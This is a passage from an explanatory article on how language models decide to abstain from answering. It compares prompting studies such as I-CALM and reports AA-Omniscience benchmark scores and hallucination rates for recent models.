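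In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to choose an answer, rate its confidence, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold and found that models used their confidence to carry out the instruction. Models may still change their behavior in the right direction but by much less than the threshold requires, as happened in several of the training experiments.

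In all four models analyzed, a model's stated confidence helped predict when it would abstain, even after accounting for its answer probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence was worse than answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Results from a decoder trained on the activations just before the answer suggest that both measures capture only part of a richer internal signal, which may be why probes of a model's internal state make good filters. The analysis excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

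### Announcing payoffs

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention through the prompt alone. Their prompt asks the model to state its confidence, announces payoffs that the model was not trained on, and adds five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The principles draw on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that one should assert only what one knows. In the main test, the payoffs were 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". These imply a confidence threshold of (0.4 + 1)/2, or 70%, above which answering scores better on average than abstaining.

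The test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure subjects. After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess, which showed how often it had withheld a correct answer. The table gives GPT-5 mini's results as shares of all questions, except in the fourth column, which gives a share of the questions it would have answered correctly. The utility column applies the 70% threshold.

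| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct answers withheld | Utility at t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45% | 52% | 3% | 1% | −0.23 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23% | 6% | 71% | 53% | +0.02 |
| Filter on stated confidence | 38% | 18% | 44% | 18% | −0.01 |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | 19% | −0.03 |

Compared with the plain question, I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers by 32 points and its right answers by 9 points. The model's abstentions were mostly sensible, because it got only about 20% of the declined questions right when it had to guess.

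It still answered too often for the payoffs in its prompt. About 64% of its answers were right, short of the required 70%, and it averaged 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by declining every question. The simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain averaged 0.45. It was the only one of the four methods to score higher than declining every question, even though it withheld more than half of the correct answers. Zong and colleagues describe that instruction as leading to excessive abstention. They are right for a user who wants more questions answered, but the instruction scored highest in the table under the payoffs they announced.

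The filter in the third row ranks answers by stated confidence and shows as many as I-CALM does. It did slightly better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini and worse on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B. Zong and colleagues score each method by the share of errors it withholds minus the share of correct answers it withholds. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM's score was 28.7% higher than that of the best filter with the same coverage. On GPT-5 mini, I-CALM also improved the calibration of stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.104 against 0.172.

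They then tested 15 combinations of model and question set, removing parts of the prompt and varying the payoffs. The payoff for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking the model for its confidence kept it from declining questions indiscriminately, and including the principles concentrated its abstentions on questions it was likely to get wrong.

### Why the tests disagree

Differences in question difficulty explain some of the gap between these results. GPT-5 mini could answer fewer than half of the PopQA questions, so even a rough estimate of which answers it knew gave it many reasons to abstain. A strong model has reason to abstain on few school mathematics questions, and at a penalty of 100 it would have to distinguish a 98% chance of being right from a 99.5% chance. But the models in Mohamadi and colleagues' test also hardly ever abstained on the hard questions in GPQA.

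The prompts also differed in ways that shouldn't matter to an ideal decision-maker. Mohamadi and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues urged caution in one phase and described the whole procedure in another. Zong and colleagues offered points for abstaining and found that those points had more influence than anything else in the prompt. Even when a payoff for abstaining and a penalty for errors imply the same threshold, a model may well react more strongly to one than the other.

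Another difference is how much the model wrote before choosing. Kumaran and colleagues limited GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen to three tokens, so any doubt between the options still showed in the probabilities when the model chose. Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments showed that a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the time it chooses. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model and abstained readily on both SimpleQA and PopQA.

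Models also respond very differently to the same instruction. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. Gemini had answered 99.9% of the questions without that instruction, so one sentence was enough to change its default of almost never abstaining. A prompt that works on one model therefore needs testing on others. Giving the same models the same questions with each kind of prompt would show how much of the disagreement comes from wording.

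### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The newest models have been tested on AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero, so the score runs from −100 to 100 and the implied confidence threshold is 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the company behind it, Artificial Analysis (2025), reported that the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero.

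A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the top score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original set. Memorized questions don't seem to distort the results much. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of those on the private ones.

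The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A model's accuracy and either its hallucination rate or its score are enough to work out the other figures. The first two rows below use figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for the original question set, and the third uses version 1.1.

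| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Score | Score if an error loses 3 | Score if an error loses 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 | −1 | −133 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 | −4 | −147 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | +43 | −29 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, adding about as many wrong answers as right ones. With a 50% threshold, this left the score unchanged, but it made the model slightly worse for anyone who loses more from an error than they gain from a correct answer. Fable 5.2 is much better at every penalty, but only about 87% of its answers are right. A user who needs 90% of answers to be right would therefore do better with a model that declined every question, unless a prompt or filter could make Fable 5.2 more cautious.

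Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4% each, but they must also get far fewer questions right than Fable 5.2. Settings of Fable 5.2 hold the three highest scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon and Argon can score at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that limits their accuracy to at most about 66%. If one of them got half the questions right, it would get 2% wrong and score 48, well behind Fable 5.2. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, it would be almost level with Fable 5.2, and with a penalty of nine points it would score +32 against Fable 5.2's −29.

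A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, so a low rate alone isn't a sign of ability. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates fewer than two billion parameters, has the next-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about one billion parameters, with a rate of 1%.

OpenAI's models have also become more cautious. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy didn't fall as a result. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the original question set was 44, one point above Fable 5.1's. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

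We can't tell from these scores what made the models more cautious. OpenAI may have halved Astra's hallucination rate by penalizing errors during reinforcement learning, by training on examples of "I don't know", or by improving the model's ability to predict which questions it can answer correctly. The score would look the same in each case. The benchmark also uses only one penalty, so it doesn't measure whether a model would adjust if the penalty changed. Testing this would require repeating the questions with several stated penalties, as Mohamadi and colleagues did with older models.

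Fable 5's AA-Omniscience score may reflect more than one model, because Anthropic's safeguards for the Fable models can pass flagged questions to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its main set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether to answer.

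### What developers report

Developers publish some results in system cards, which describe a model's testing before release. Anthropic usually uses a format similar to AA-Omniscience. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had the model answer factual questions from three benchmarks without web search, graded each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and subtracted the incorrect share from the correct share. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6.

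Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that this model abstains less than Mythos 5 on questions of this kind, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. This agrees with the AA-Omniscience results for Fable 5 and 5.1. Neither score measures calibration in the usual sense, because neither uses the model's stated confidence.

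A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without its definition, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI published its launch post in September 2026, withdrew it and republished it later that day with different evaluation results. Fortune (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2%. OpenAI said it withdrew the post for reasons unrelated to the benchmark figures. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model, but it used a different test, so the results needn't conflict. A model that gets 96% of questions right, gets 2% wrong and declines 2% has an error rate of 2% over all questions, and a hallucination rate of 50% by AA-Omniscience's definition.
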